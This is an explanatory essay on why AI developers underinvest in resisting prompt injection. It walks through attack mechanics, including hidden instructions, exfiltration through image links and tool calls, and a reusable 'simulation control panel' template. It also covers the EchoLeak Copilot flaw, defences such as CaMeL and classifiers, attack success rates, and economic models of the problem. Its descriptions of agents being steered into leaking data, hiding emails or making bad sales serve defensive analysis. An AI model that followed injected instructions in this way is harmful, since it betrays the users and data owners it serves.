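# Why AI developers underinvest in fixing prompt injection, and what incentives would change it

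## Prompt injection and the parties who pay for it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read, worded so that the model follows them. The programmer Simon Willison and others coined the term in 2022. The attack matters most for agents, which are AI models that can use tools and take actions, such as sending email or running code. A successful injection can make an agent send a company's files to a stranger, rather than only spoiling an answer as it would in a plain chatbot.

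Sometimes the attacker is the user and types the malicious text directly. In indirect prompt injection, the text reaches the model through content the agent fetches, such as a web page, an email or a file. The user is then the victim and often sees nothing unusual.

The developer, meaning the firm that trains the model and sells access to it, can make the model more resistant to prompt injection. When an attack succeeds, much of the loss falls on the firms that deploy agents and on the people whose data those agents can access. Economists generally expect a firm to spend too little on preventing losses that others bear. Whether AI developers fit that pattern depends on how the attack works, who could stop it and how much that would cost.

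### Why a model cannot tell an order from a document

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In an agent, the software around the model assembles that sequence, usually starting with standing instructions from the product's developer, followed by the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched so far. If the model outputs a command to open a file, the software opens it, adds the contents to the sequence and runs the model again.

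Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, explains that the software attaches external text to the user's prompt and gives the model the combination. Anyone who controls part of the external text can put instructions in it for the model. The attacker needs no special file format and can hide the instructions from human readers, for example by using white text on a white background.

Programmers have mostly eliminated a similar fault in older software called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly written program runs them. The fix was the parameterised query, which separates commands from data so that the database engine never runs the data. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no place for such a barrier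 because they only ever predict the next token. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, or mark fetched text as untrusted, but this only lowers the odds of an attack succeeding and doesn't create a boundary that the model enforces. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider without them can steer, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

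It is unsettled how much of this weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way firms train them. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* says general safeguards are not possible with today's models, but it also attributes the models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices, and acknowledges that science cannot yet determine how much each factor contributes. If the weakness is mostly inherent, further spending by developers on making models resistant may achieve little, and the money would do more good limiting what agents can access. If it comes mostly from training, developers are in the best position to reduce it.

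### How an injection becomes a theft

An injected instruction can use only the powers the agent already has. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) named the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An email assistant has all three from the start, because the inbox is full of private correspondence, any stranger can send it a message, and the assistant can write to anyone.

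Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, applies this to an email assistant. The assistant could process only mail from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the assistant less useful, which is why deployers don't simply adopt all of them.

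The last step is exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. Microsoft lists several routes, some of which don't look like sending data. The agent can display an image whose web address contains the stolen data, so that the victim's browser sends the data when it loads the image. It can offer a link for the user to click, or use a tool that writes to a public site. It can also leak a single bit by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can see which it did. Because the routes can be this subtle, defences that only block the ones already discovered will always have gaps. Some attacks have aims other than stealing data. For example, an agent with the right permissions could send phishing links to the user's colleagues from the user's real account.

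Vendors nonetheless usually respond by blocking the route through which data can leave. Willison listed fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025, and found that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly in this way. This protects the product but leaves the model as easy to steer as before. It also does nothing for users who connect tools from different makers, because even carefully built tools can still, in combination, give a model access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

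### What each party controls and loses

Five parties matter to the economics of prompt injection. One is the deployer, the firm that builds the model into a product or workflow and decides what the model may read and do. Another is the data owner, the person or firm whose data an attack exposes, who often has no contract with the developer.

| Party | What it controls | What it stands to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
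| Developer | How readily the model follows instructions in fetched text; what buyers learn about this | Reputation and sales; other losses only where contract or law sends them back |
| Deployer | The agent's data, tools and filters; when it must ask for approval | Customers, the cost of handling the incident, its own data |
| User | The tasks, the permissions granted, the approvals clicked | Private data, money, control over actions taken in the user's name |
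| Data owner | Very little; may not know that an agent can read the data | Privacy, trade secrets, money |
| Attacker | The injected text and where to plant it | The effort of writing it, and some risk of prosecution |

The Frontier Model Forum also counts toolmakers and the sites that agents visit among those responsible for agent security, which it calls a "shared responsibility". All of these parties can improve security, but that doesn't settle who should pay for it, and the Forum, as a body of developers, has an interest in how people answer that question.

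One firm can hold two of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it decides both how well the model resists prompt injection and what the agent may access, and it deals with its own customers when something goes wrong. When OpenAI sells the same model to another company, that company decides what the agent may access and handles most of the customer complaints. The deployer's role can also be split between a software vendor that builds the agent and an organisation that buys it and sets its permissions.

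### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot illustrates these roles. Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, answers employees' questions using their employer's mail and documents. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering the product. In January 2025 they found that one email from outside could make Copilot send internal data to the sender. The employee did not have to click anything. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot pulled in the email while answering. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute,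 rates its severity as 9.3, or critical.

OpenAI supplied the model. When Microsoft added Anthropic's models to Copilot in September 2025, it said that OpenAI's would continue to power the product. OpenAI did not run the service, however: according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot did its processing on Azure OpenAI, which is Microsoft's own cloud service. (The line has since moved. Under Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), a notice to customers, OpenAI now also operates some models for Copilot itself, and the setting switched itself on in July 2026 for eligible customers whose administrators did nothing.)

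Microsoft built everything around Copilot's model, including the defences that failed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the sequence of failures. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed the email. A filter meant to strip outside links from Copilot's answers missed one link format. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites, a Microsoft Teams service, would forward a request to an outside address.

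Microsoft could have stopped the leak at any of these points. It could also have separated outsiders' mail from internal documents, which Reddy and Gujral think might have blocked the attack altogether. OpenAI could have made the attack less likely to succeed with a model that ignored instructions in retrieved mail. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that a lasting fix might come from either the models or mandatory guardrails in the applications built on them. Customers could do less to prevent the leak. They could have used Microsoft's labelling tools to keep sensitive files away from Copilot, but they could not see the flaw, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left most organisations at risk.

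Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. It tried a fix in April, found further problems in May and deployed the full fix that month. The public advisory followed on 11 June. Gruss called five months very long for a flaw of this kind and attributed part of the delay to its novelty, because it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. The changes that Reddy and Gujral report, such as stripping certain links and images from incoming content, are changes to the product, and their timeline does not mention OpenAI.

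The exposed data belonged to Microsoft's customers and included chat histories, stored documents, Teams conversations and, in principle, anything else Copilot could reach. A company's files also hold information about its clients and staff, most of whom never agreed to anything with Microsoft or OpenAI.

There is no known case of a criminal using EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known weaponised prompt injection to take data from a production system, but researchers carried it out to show it was possible. Microsoft has ruled out exploitation in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and because it runs the servers, it is better placed than anyone to know. Still, one would not expect victims to have come forward, because the attack concealed its source from the user.

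Other injections have appeared outside the laboratory. In September 2025, Willison (2025) told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection, and he worried that people would not take the risk seriously until somebody did. Microsoft has since found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, planted behind "summarize" buttons so that AI assistants would favour those companies in later answers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Hidden text is proof of an attempt, but it doesn't show that anyone lost money. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

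The attacker can also be a legitimate company. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud said in December 2026 it would stop sending AI agents prompts that requested data from users' machines, a practice it had treated as an anti-abuse measure.

### The economic terms

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on someone who is not party to it. The risk to a Copilot customer's clients is an externality when OpenAI decides how much to spend on making a model resistant to prompt injection, or when Microsoft decides how many engineers to assign to a repair. The risk to the customer is less clearly an externality, because the customer has a contract with Microsoft and could in principle bargain for more safety.

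Such bargaining is difficult when one side knows something important that the other does not, a problem called information asymmetry. Between January and June 2025, Microsoft and Aim knew about EchoLeak, but the customers paying for Copilot did not. The secrecy had a good reason, since an early announcement would also have informed attackers, but buyers cannot pay extra to avoid a flaw they don't know about.

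Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It can affect both a developer whose contracts shield it from claims and a customer who leaves sensitive files unlabelled, expecting Microsoft to patch the product or an insurer to pay. Insurers watch for moral hazard, and Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list its absence among their conditions for an insurable risk in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They think the lethal trifecta calls for controls before anyone offers cover.

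The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For EchoLeak, that was probably Microsoft, because one change on its servers protected every customer. Otherwise, each business using Copilot would have had to sort through its own files, and more than 10,000 businesses were already using it by mid-2024. For prompt injection in general, the least-cost avoider may instead be the model's developer, because a more resistant model protects every product built on it.

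A developer underinvests in fixing prompt injection when spending one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of harm, counting harm to everyone. Suppose that another $1 million of work on a model would spare deployers, users and data owners $3 million in expected losses, but the developer would recover only $200,000 through extra sales. Society would benefit from the work, but a developer that considers only its own profit won't do it because it would lose $800,000. The calculation must include lost usefulness as well as spending on salaries and computing, since an agent that refuses to read strangers' email is safer but less valuable.

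By this standard, a successful attack does not prove underinvestment. If David C is right that some risk will always remain, then some injections will still succeed against a developer's models even when it spends exactly the right amount. Showing underinvestment means showing that the next dollar spent would have prevented more than a dollar of harm, which requires knowing what the available defences cost and how far they reduce the share of attacks that succeed.

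## What defences cost and how well they work

There are four main ways to defend an agent against prompt injection. The developer can train the model to resist. Developers or deployers can also put classifiers around the model, build the agent so that untrusted text cannot steer it, or restrict what the agent may do. Training costs the developer money before release. The other three mostly burden whoever runs the agent, with higher bills, slower answers, unfinished tasks and time spent approving actions.

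Researchers usually measure a defence by its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants under stated test conditions. This rate can depend more on those conditions than on the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A low rate therefore means little unless readers know whether the attacker could adapt, how many tries it had and which safeguards were on.

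### Training the model to resist

To train a model to resist prompt injection, a developer puts injected instructions into practice tasks and rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying them. This training needs a steady supply of good attacks. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes running adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini and using the results to harden them.

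OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red by rewarding it for finding prompts that made other models break their higher-priority instructions, then used those prompts to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that one technique, which plants fake reasoning for the model to mistake for its own, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. GPT-Red also got Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in an OpenAI office, to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

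Only the developer can train a closed model to resist prompt injection. A deployer could retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, but would need example attacks to train on and the expertise to do it. The developer pays for staff and computing, mostly before release. After that, deployers get the protection without changing anything.

The training could also make the model less useful. People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document, such as the installation steps in a software manual, and a model that has learned to distrust fetched text might refuse to follow them. OpenAI says its training preserves the ability to complete legitimate tasks.

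### Classifiers around the model

A classifier is a separate check that labels text or actions as safe or suspicious. Developers can build classifiers into their products, and deployers can add their own or buy them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which works with the company's cloud security product, and "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text to show the model where it came from.

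Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on how it tested the model, describes two layers of defence against prompt injection. Probes inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both layers.

The benefit varies a lot by setting. In Anthropic's coding test, probes cut the attack success rate against the older Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. When the same model operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, probes cut the rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from seven to eight out of 14. Auto mode did far better in the browser test, cutting the rate from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and from 29.7% to zero for Claude Mythos 5.

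Each check uses computing power and can add delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. That monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, not specifically for injections, but an injection monitor would have to read much of the same traffic.

Defences also cause false alarms, which stop legitimate work. Anthropic's results on prompt injection don't include a false-alarm rate. A classifier that blocked every action would have an attack success rate of zero, so without a false-alarm rate it is hard to tell how much legitimate work was blocked to reach that result.

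### Separating instructions from data

Training and classifiers lower the odds of an attack succeeding. A third approach aims to guarantee that untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions, by building that restriction into the software around the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025).

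Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do, so an attacker who can edit the notes can redirect it. CaMeL splits the work:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, find the document's name, fetch the document, send it.
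2. A quarantined model reads the notes and pulls out the address and the name. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes has nothing to act with.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the address came from notes that an outsider could edit, the policy can block the email or ask the user.

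Steps 1 and 2 alone would not be enough, because the attacker could leave the program unchanged and replace Bob's address with another. The labels are meant to catch that substitution.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's design rules out some of the tasks it failed. If the user says "do whatever this email asks", the privileged model cannot plan the steps, because it is never given the email's contents.

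At the median, CaMeL also used roughly 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as ordinary tool use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a task that normally needs 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost $0.60 without CaMeL and about $1.67 with it.

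The value of spending the extra $1.07 per task depends on how often attacks come and how much they cost. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack and 2% of those attacks would succeed, CaMeL prevents two thefts per million tasks. It then pays for itself only if the average theft costs more than about $535,000, even before counting the tasks it can't finish. CaMeL might therefore be worth its price for an agent that can move a company's money, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters.

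CaMeL needs no change to the model, so the deployer, or whoever writes the agent's software, can adopt it without the developer's help. But someone has to write the security policies, and if they require the user's approval too often, people will get annoyed and approve everything. CaMeL's guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from making the quarantined model return a false summary, which does harm if the user believes it. Microsoft has a similar design, FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to block indirect injections.

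### Limiting what the agent may do

The fourth defence is meant to make injections harmless when they get through. Developers can do this by removing one element of Willison's lethal trifecta or by requiring a person's approval before certain actions. TechRepublic recommends mandatory approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations. It also recommends that the application's code check every tool call against what the user is authorised to do.

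Deployers and users control most of these limits, which make the agent less autonomous. An agent that has to stop and ask for permission saves them less work.

OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and bad outcomes overall from 18.8% to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra was already more careful, and its overall rate only fell from 3.4% to 3.0%. Its rate of data exfiltration didn't improve (4.3% without the policy, 4.5% with it). These tests mostly concern a model's own carelessness, so they are indirect evidence about attacks. The policy is also just more text for the model to follow, so an injection might override it, a weakness that a check in the application's code doesn't have.

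Permissions work best against actions that look out of place, and a skilled attacker will avoid those. In one test scenario from the security firm Gray Swan, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. The attacker injects an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, and no deployer would require human approval each time.

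### The public competition

That scenario comes from a large public competition in attacking agents, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, and offered $40,000 in prizes. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the paper. Participants saw the models under random false names, which made it harder to favour or punish a particular company.

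Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping systems, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. The organisers left the four scenarios from a trial round out of the final rates. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Software checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply.

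In all, 8,648 attacks succeeded, or about 3.2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13.

These rates don't measure how often real attacks on real agents succeed. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to their attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Few real attackers have all of these advantages, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates may be too low in one respect, though, because the denominator includes attempts that participants never submitted for judging, which all count as failures.

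The differences between models are more informative than the absolute attack success rates. Attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science test, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is. The comparison is imperfect because the organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

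Meta trained its open-weight model SecAlign-70B specifically to resist prompt injection, but it still did worse than the Claude and GPT models.

The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which tells the agent it is inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. If the same attack works on models from different companies, the cause is probably something in how all of them learn to follow instructions.

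### Figures from the developers' system cards

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but the tests differ so much that most published figures cannot be compared. Where a developer reported results with extended reasoning both on and off, the figures below are those with it on.

| Model | Test and who ran it | Could the attacker adapt? | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
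| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks; Anthropic | No, fixed attacks | None | 0.5% on one try, 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | No | None | 0.2% on one try, 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | No | Whatever OpenAI's public service included | 3.1% on one try, 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks; Gray Swan for OpenAI | No, fixed attacks | Not stated | 27.0% within 15 |
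| GPT-6 Astra | Same | No | On | 8.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's indirect attacks; OpenAI | AI attacker; adaptation to this model not stated | Not stated | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Same | Not stated | 0.21% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Coding, 40 scenarios; Anthropic with Gray Swan's Shade tool | Yes, but on earlier models | None, then probes | 0.56%, then 0.18% of attempts |
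| Claude Opus 5 | Computer use, 14 scenarios; Anthropic with Shade | Yes, on the test scenarios | None, then probes | 0.54%, then 0.25% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios; Anthropic | Anthropic calls the test adaptive | None, then auto mode | 3.70%, then 0% of attempts |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 20.0% and 27.0%, because the second test used a larger set of attacks. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe. Comparisons within each test are more reliable. In Anthropic's test, the best model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 tries. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards, so any safeguards on the other companies' services would have narrowed the gap.

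Different tests can rank even one company's models in opposite orders. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the Terra variant and 2.94% against Luna, which made Luna look the safest. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

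The size of an improvement also depends on the test. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of GPT-Red's attacks fell about eighteenfold, while the success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell about threefold. A little of this difference comes from how the two tests count attempts. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, and a model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against. The threefold figure is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist unfamiliar attackers.

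VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding test. The later Opus 4.8 failed 7.03% of the time in the coding test that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 may have been the weaker model, but a stronger attacker in the later test could also explain the difference.

Newer models are already out. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark in September 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists Gemini 4 Argon in October, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Because the rates fell this much from one release to the next, they may well have changed again.

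### How a small rate grows

A 0.2% chance of success sounds negligible, but an attacker can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. Anthropic reported 2.0% for Opus 5. Rounding can explain only some of the difference, because even a single-attempt rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

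The rest is probably because the tries aren't independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated successes in the same scenario count only once on this measure. As an extreme example, suppose all the successes fell in one of the benchmark's 28 scenarios. An average success rate of 0.2% per try would then mean 5.6% in that scenario and zero in the other 27. After 15 tries, the attacker would have a 58% chance of success in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, for an average of 2.1%. That is close to the reported figure, but it is only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown.

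Anthropic's computer-use test shows the same clustering. Without safeguards, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, about two-thirds of the scenarios would have had at least one success.

Because of this clustering, most deployers face a lower risk than the average. A company whose agent does something like the weak scenario faces a much higher one, and it can't tell that from the average figure alone.

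Repeated attacks were a bigger problem for older models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a very strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. Opus 4.6 did worse when it operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200 tries, with the latter figure falling to 57.1% when safeguards were used.

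Attackers can also reuse a working attack on many victims. Anthropic points out that a single malicious web page can compromise any agent that reads it. The average success rate is misleading because it includes the failed attempts attackers made while searching for an attack that works. When Gray Swan reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again, even on the Claude and GPT models. A criminal could find a working attack privately, in a few thousand tries, and then post it where many agents will read it.

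### How far effort can go

One reading of these numbers is that resistance to prompt injection depends largely on how hard a developer works at it. Models of similar ability differ widely in their resistance, and successive models from the same company improve quickly. In Gray Swan's rerun of old attacks, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. In Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, less than a tenth as many attempts succeeded against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Gains like these would be surprising if the weakness were mostly inherent in language models.

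I̶t is possible to read too much into them, however.

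## Why a developer's best level of spending falls short of society's

The US Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), applied the externality argument to cybersecurity in general. How far a developer's spending on resistance falls short of society's best level depends on the developer's share of the loss and how quickly spending reduces that loss.

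### A model with one developer

Suppose prompt injection against one developer's model would cost everyone together $100 million a year if the developer did nothing about it. Call this loss *L*. If the developer spends *x* million dollars a year on resistance, the loss falls to

*L* / (1 + *x*).

The numbers are invented, but it is plausible that each extra million dollars of spending prevents less loss than the one before, if developers make the easiest improvements first. The first million halves the loss. The ninth saves $1.1 million and the tenth only $0.9 million, so society does best if the developer spends $9 million.

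The developer bears only a share *s* of the loss, through lost sales, a damaged reputation and any claims that reach it. It therefore tries to minimise *x* + *sL*/(1 + *x*), which is its spending plus its share of the remaining loss. This sum is lowest when one more dollar of spending would save the developer exactly one dollar, at

*x* = √(*sL*) − 1.

| Developer's share of the loss | Yearly spending ($m) | Remaining loss ($m) | Total cost to society ($m) |
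| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Spending the ideal amount saves society $81 million compared with doing nothing. A developer that bears 25% of the loss spends less than half that amount but still saves society $76 million, or 94% of the possible savings. Raising the developer's share from 4% to 25% saves society $27 million a year, while raising it from 25% to 100% saves only another $5 million. If real defences follow this curve, a developer could bear far less than the full loss and still spend enough to achieve most of the possible savings.

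A partial share achieves much less when defences are expensive. Suppose each dollar is only a tenth as productive, so that the loss falls to *L*/(1 + 0.1*x*). A developer with a 4% share then spends nothing. One with a 25% share spends $5.8 million, which reduces society's total cost to $69 million. The ideal spending is $21.6 million, which would reduce the total to $53 million. The 25% share now captures about two-thirds of the possible gain.

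Large upfront costs can widen this gap. Suppose the original curve applies only after the developer has spent $20 million on building an automated attacker to train against. With a 25% share of the loss, the developer bears $25 million if it does nothing. If it builds the attacker and then chooses its best level of further spending, it bears $29 million (20 for the attacker, 4 for further work and 5 for its share of the remaining loss). The developer therefore does nothing, and society bears a $100 million loss when the best level of spending would have reduced the total, including remaining losses, to $39 million.

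A developer that bears only part of the loss may also spend nothing if returns don't diminish. If every $1 million spent prevents $3 million of harm, up to some limit, a developer that bears less than a third of the loss will spend nothing, while one that bears more than a third will spend up to the limit.

It isn't clear which of these cases is closest to prompt injection. The large improvements between successive models suggest spending has been productive. But Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection of attacks may just repeat the same one. A developer could therefore spend more without making its agents any more secure.

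### How much a firm should spend on its own losses

The curve is a special case of one in Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, who asked how much a firm should spend to protect its own information. In their model, an attack succeeds with probability *v* if the firm does nothing extra, and spending *z* reduces this to

*v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*,

where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. Setting both to 1 gives the curve above. The firm in their model bears the whole loss, so its best choice is also the best choice for society as long as nobody else is harmed.

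Gordon and Loeb proved that, for this family of curves and one other, the best level of spending is never more than about 37% of the expected loss. When *β* is 1, the limit is 25%. In the example above, the ideal $9 million is only 9% of the $100 million at stake. So a developer that spends far less than the harm injection could cause is not necessarily neglecting the problem.

The 25% limit depends on the shape of the curve and on there being no fixed costs. With the $20 million attacker, the ideal total spending is $29 million, or 29% of the loss, which is above the limit. If every dollar removed $1.10 of loss until none was left, the ideal would be about 91% of the loss.

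Their other family of curves describes information that is very hard to protect once it is highly vulnerable. The best level of spending on it rises with vulnerability and then falls. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, a firm should spend nothing when the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. If a model is so easy to hijack that the next round of training would barely help, the same logic favours restricting what the agent can access until better training methods exist.

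### How the price of a model rewards safety

The share *s* includes the effect of incidents on the developer's prices, as well as lawsuits and bad publicity. A deployer that expects fewer incidents should be willing to pay more for a model, so some of the deployer's losses can reach the developer through lower prices. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much of the benefit of fewer incidents reaches the developer this way.

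One developer sells a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use it for customer service. The model lowers their costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as giving a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. In the main version, the deployers bear all the accident costs they face as businesses, and the developer has no liability and suffers no damage to its reputation. Events happen in this order:

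1. The developer decides how much safety training to do and pays for it.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much extra safety training to do for its own product.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, and prices adjust to demand.

Tsoy solves the model backwards, because everyone makes each choice with the later steps in mind. When deployers decide how much to sell, one with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals, so each has a strong reason to invest in safety. Together they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each deployer's gain comes from its rivals.

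The fee divides the deployer's gain from using the model between the deployer and the developer. A developer with half the bargaining power gets half the gain under a subscription, but less under per-token fees. A per-token fee adds to the deployer's cost on every sale, so the deployer loses business as well as paying the fee. The developer therefore can't charge as much before the deal stops being worthwhile for the deployer.

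The developer therefore pays for all its safety training but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose another $1 million of training would be worth $180,000 to each of ten deployers, or $1.8 million in total. If the developer captures half of that through higher fees, it receives $900,000 and loses $100,000, so it doesn't do the extra training.

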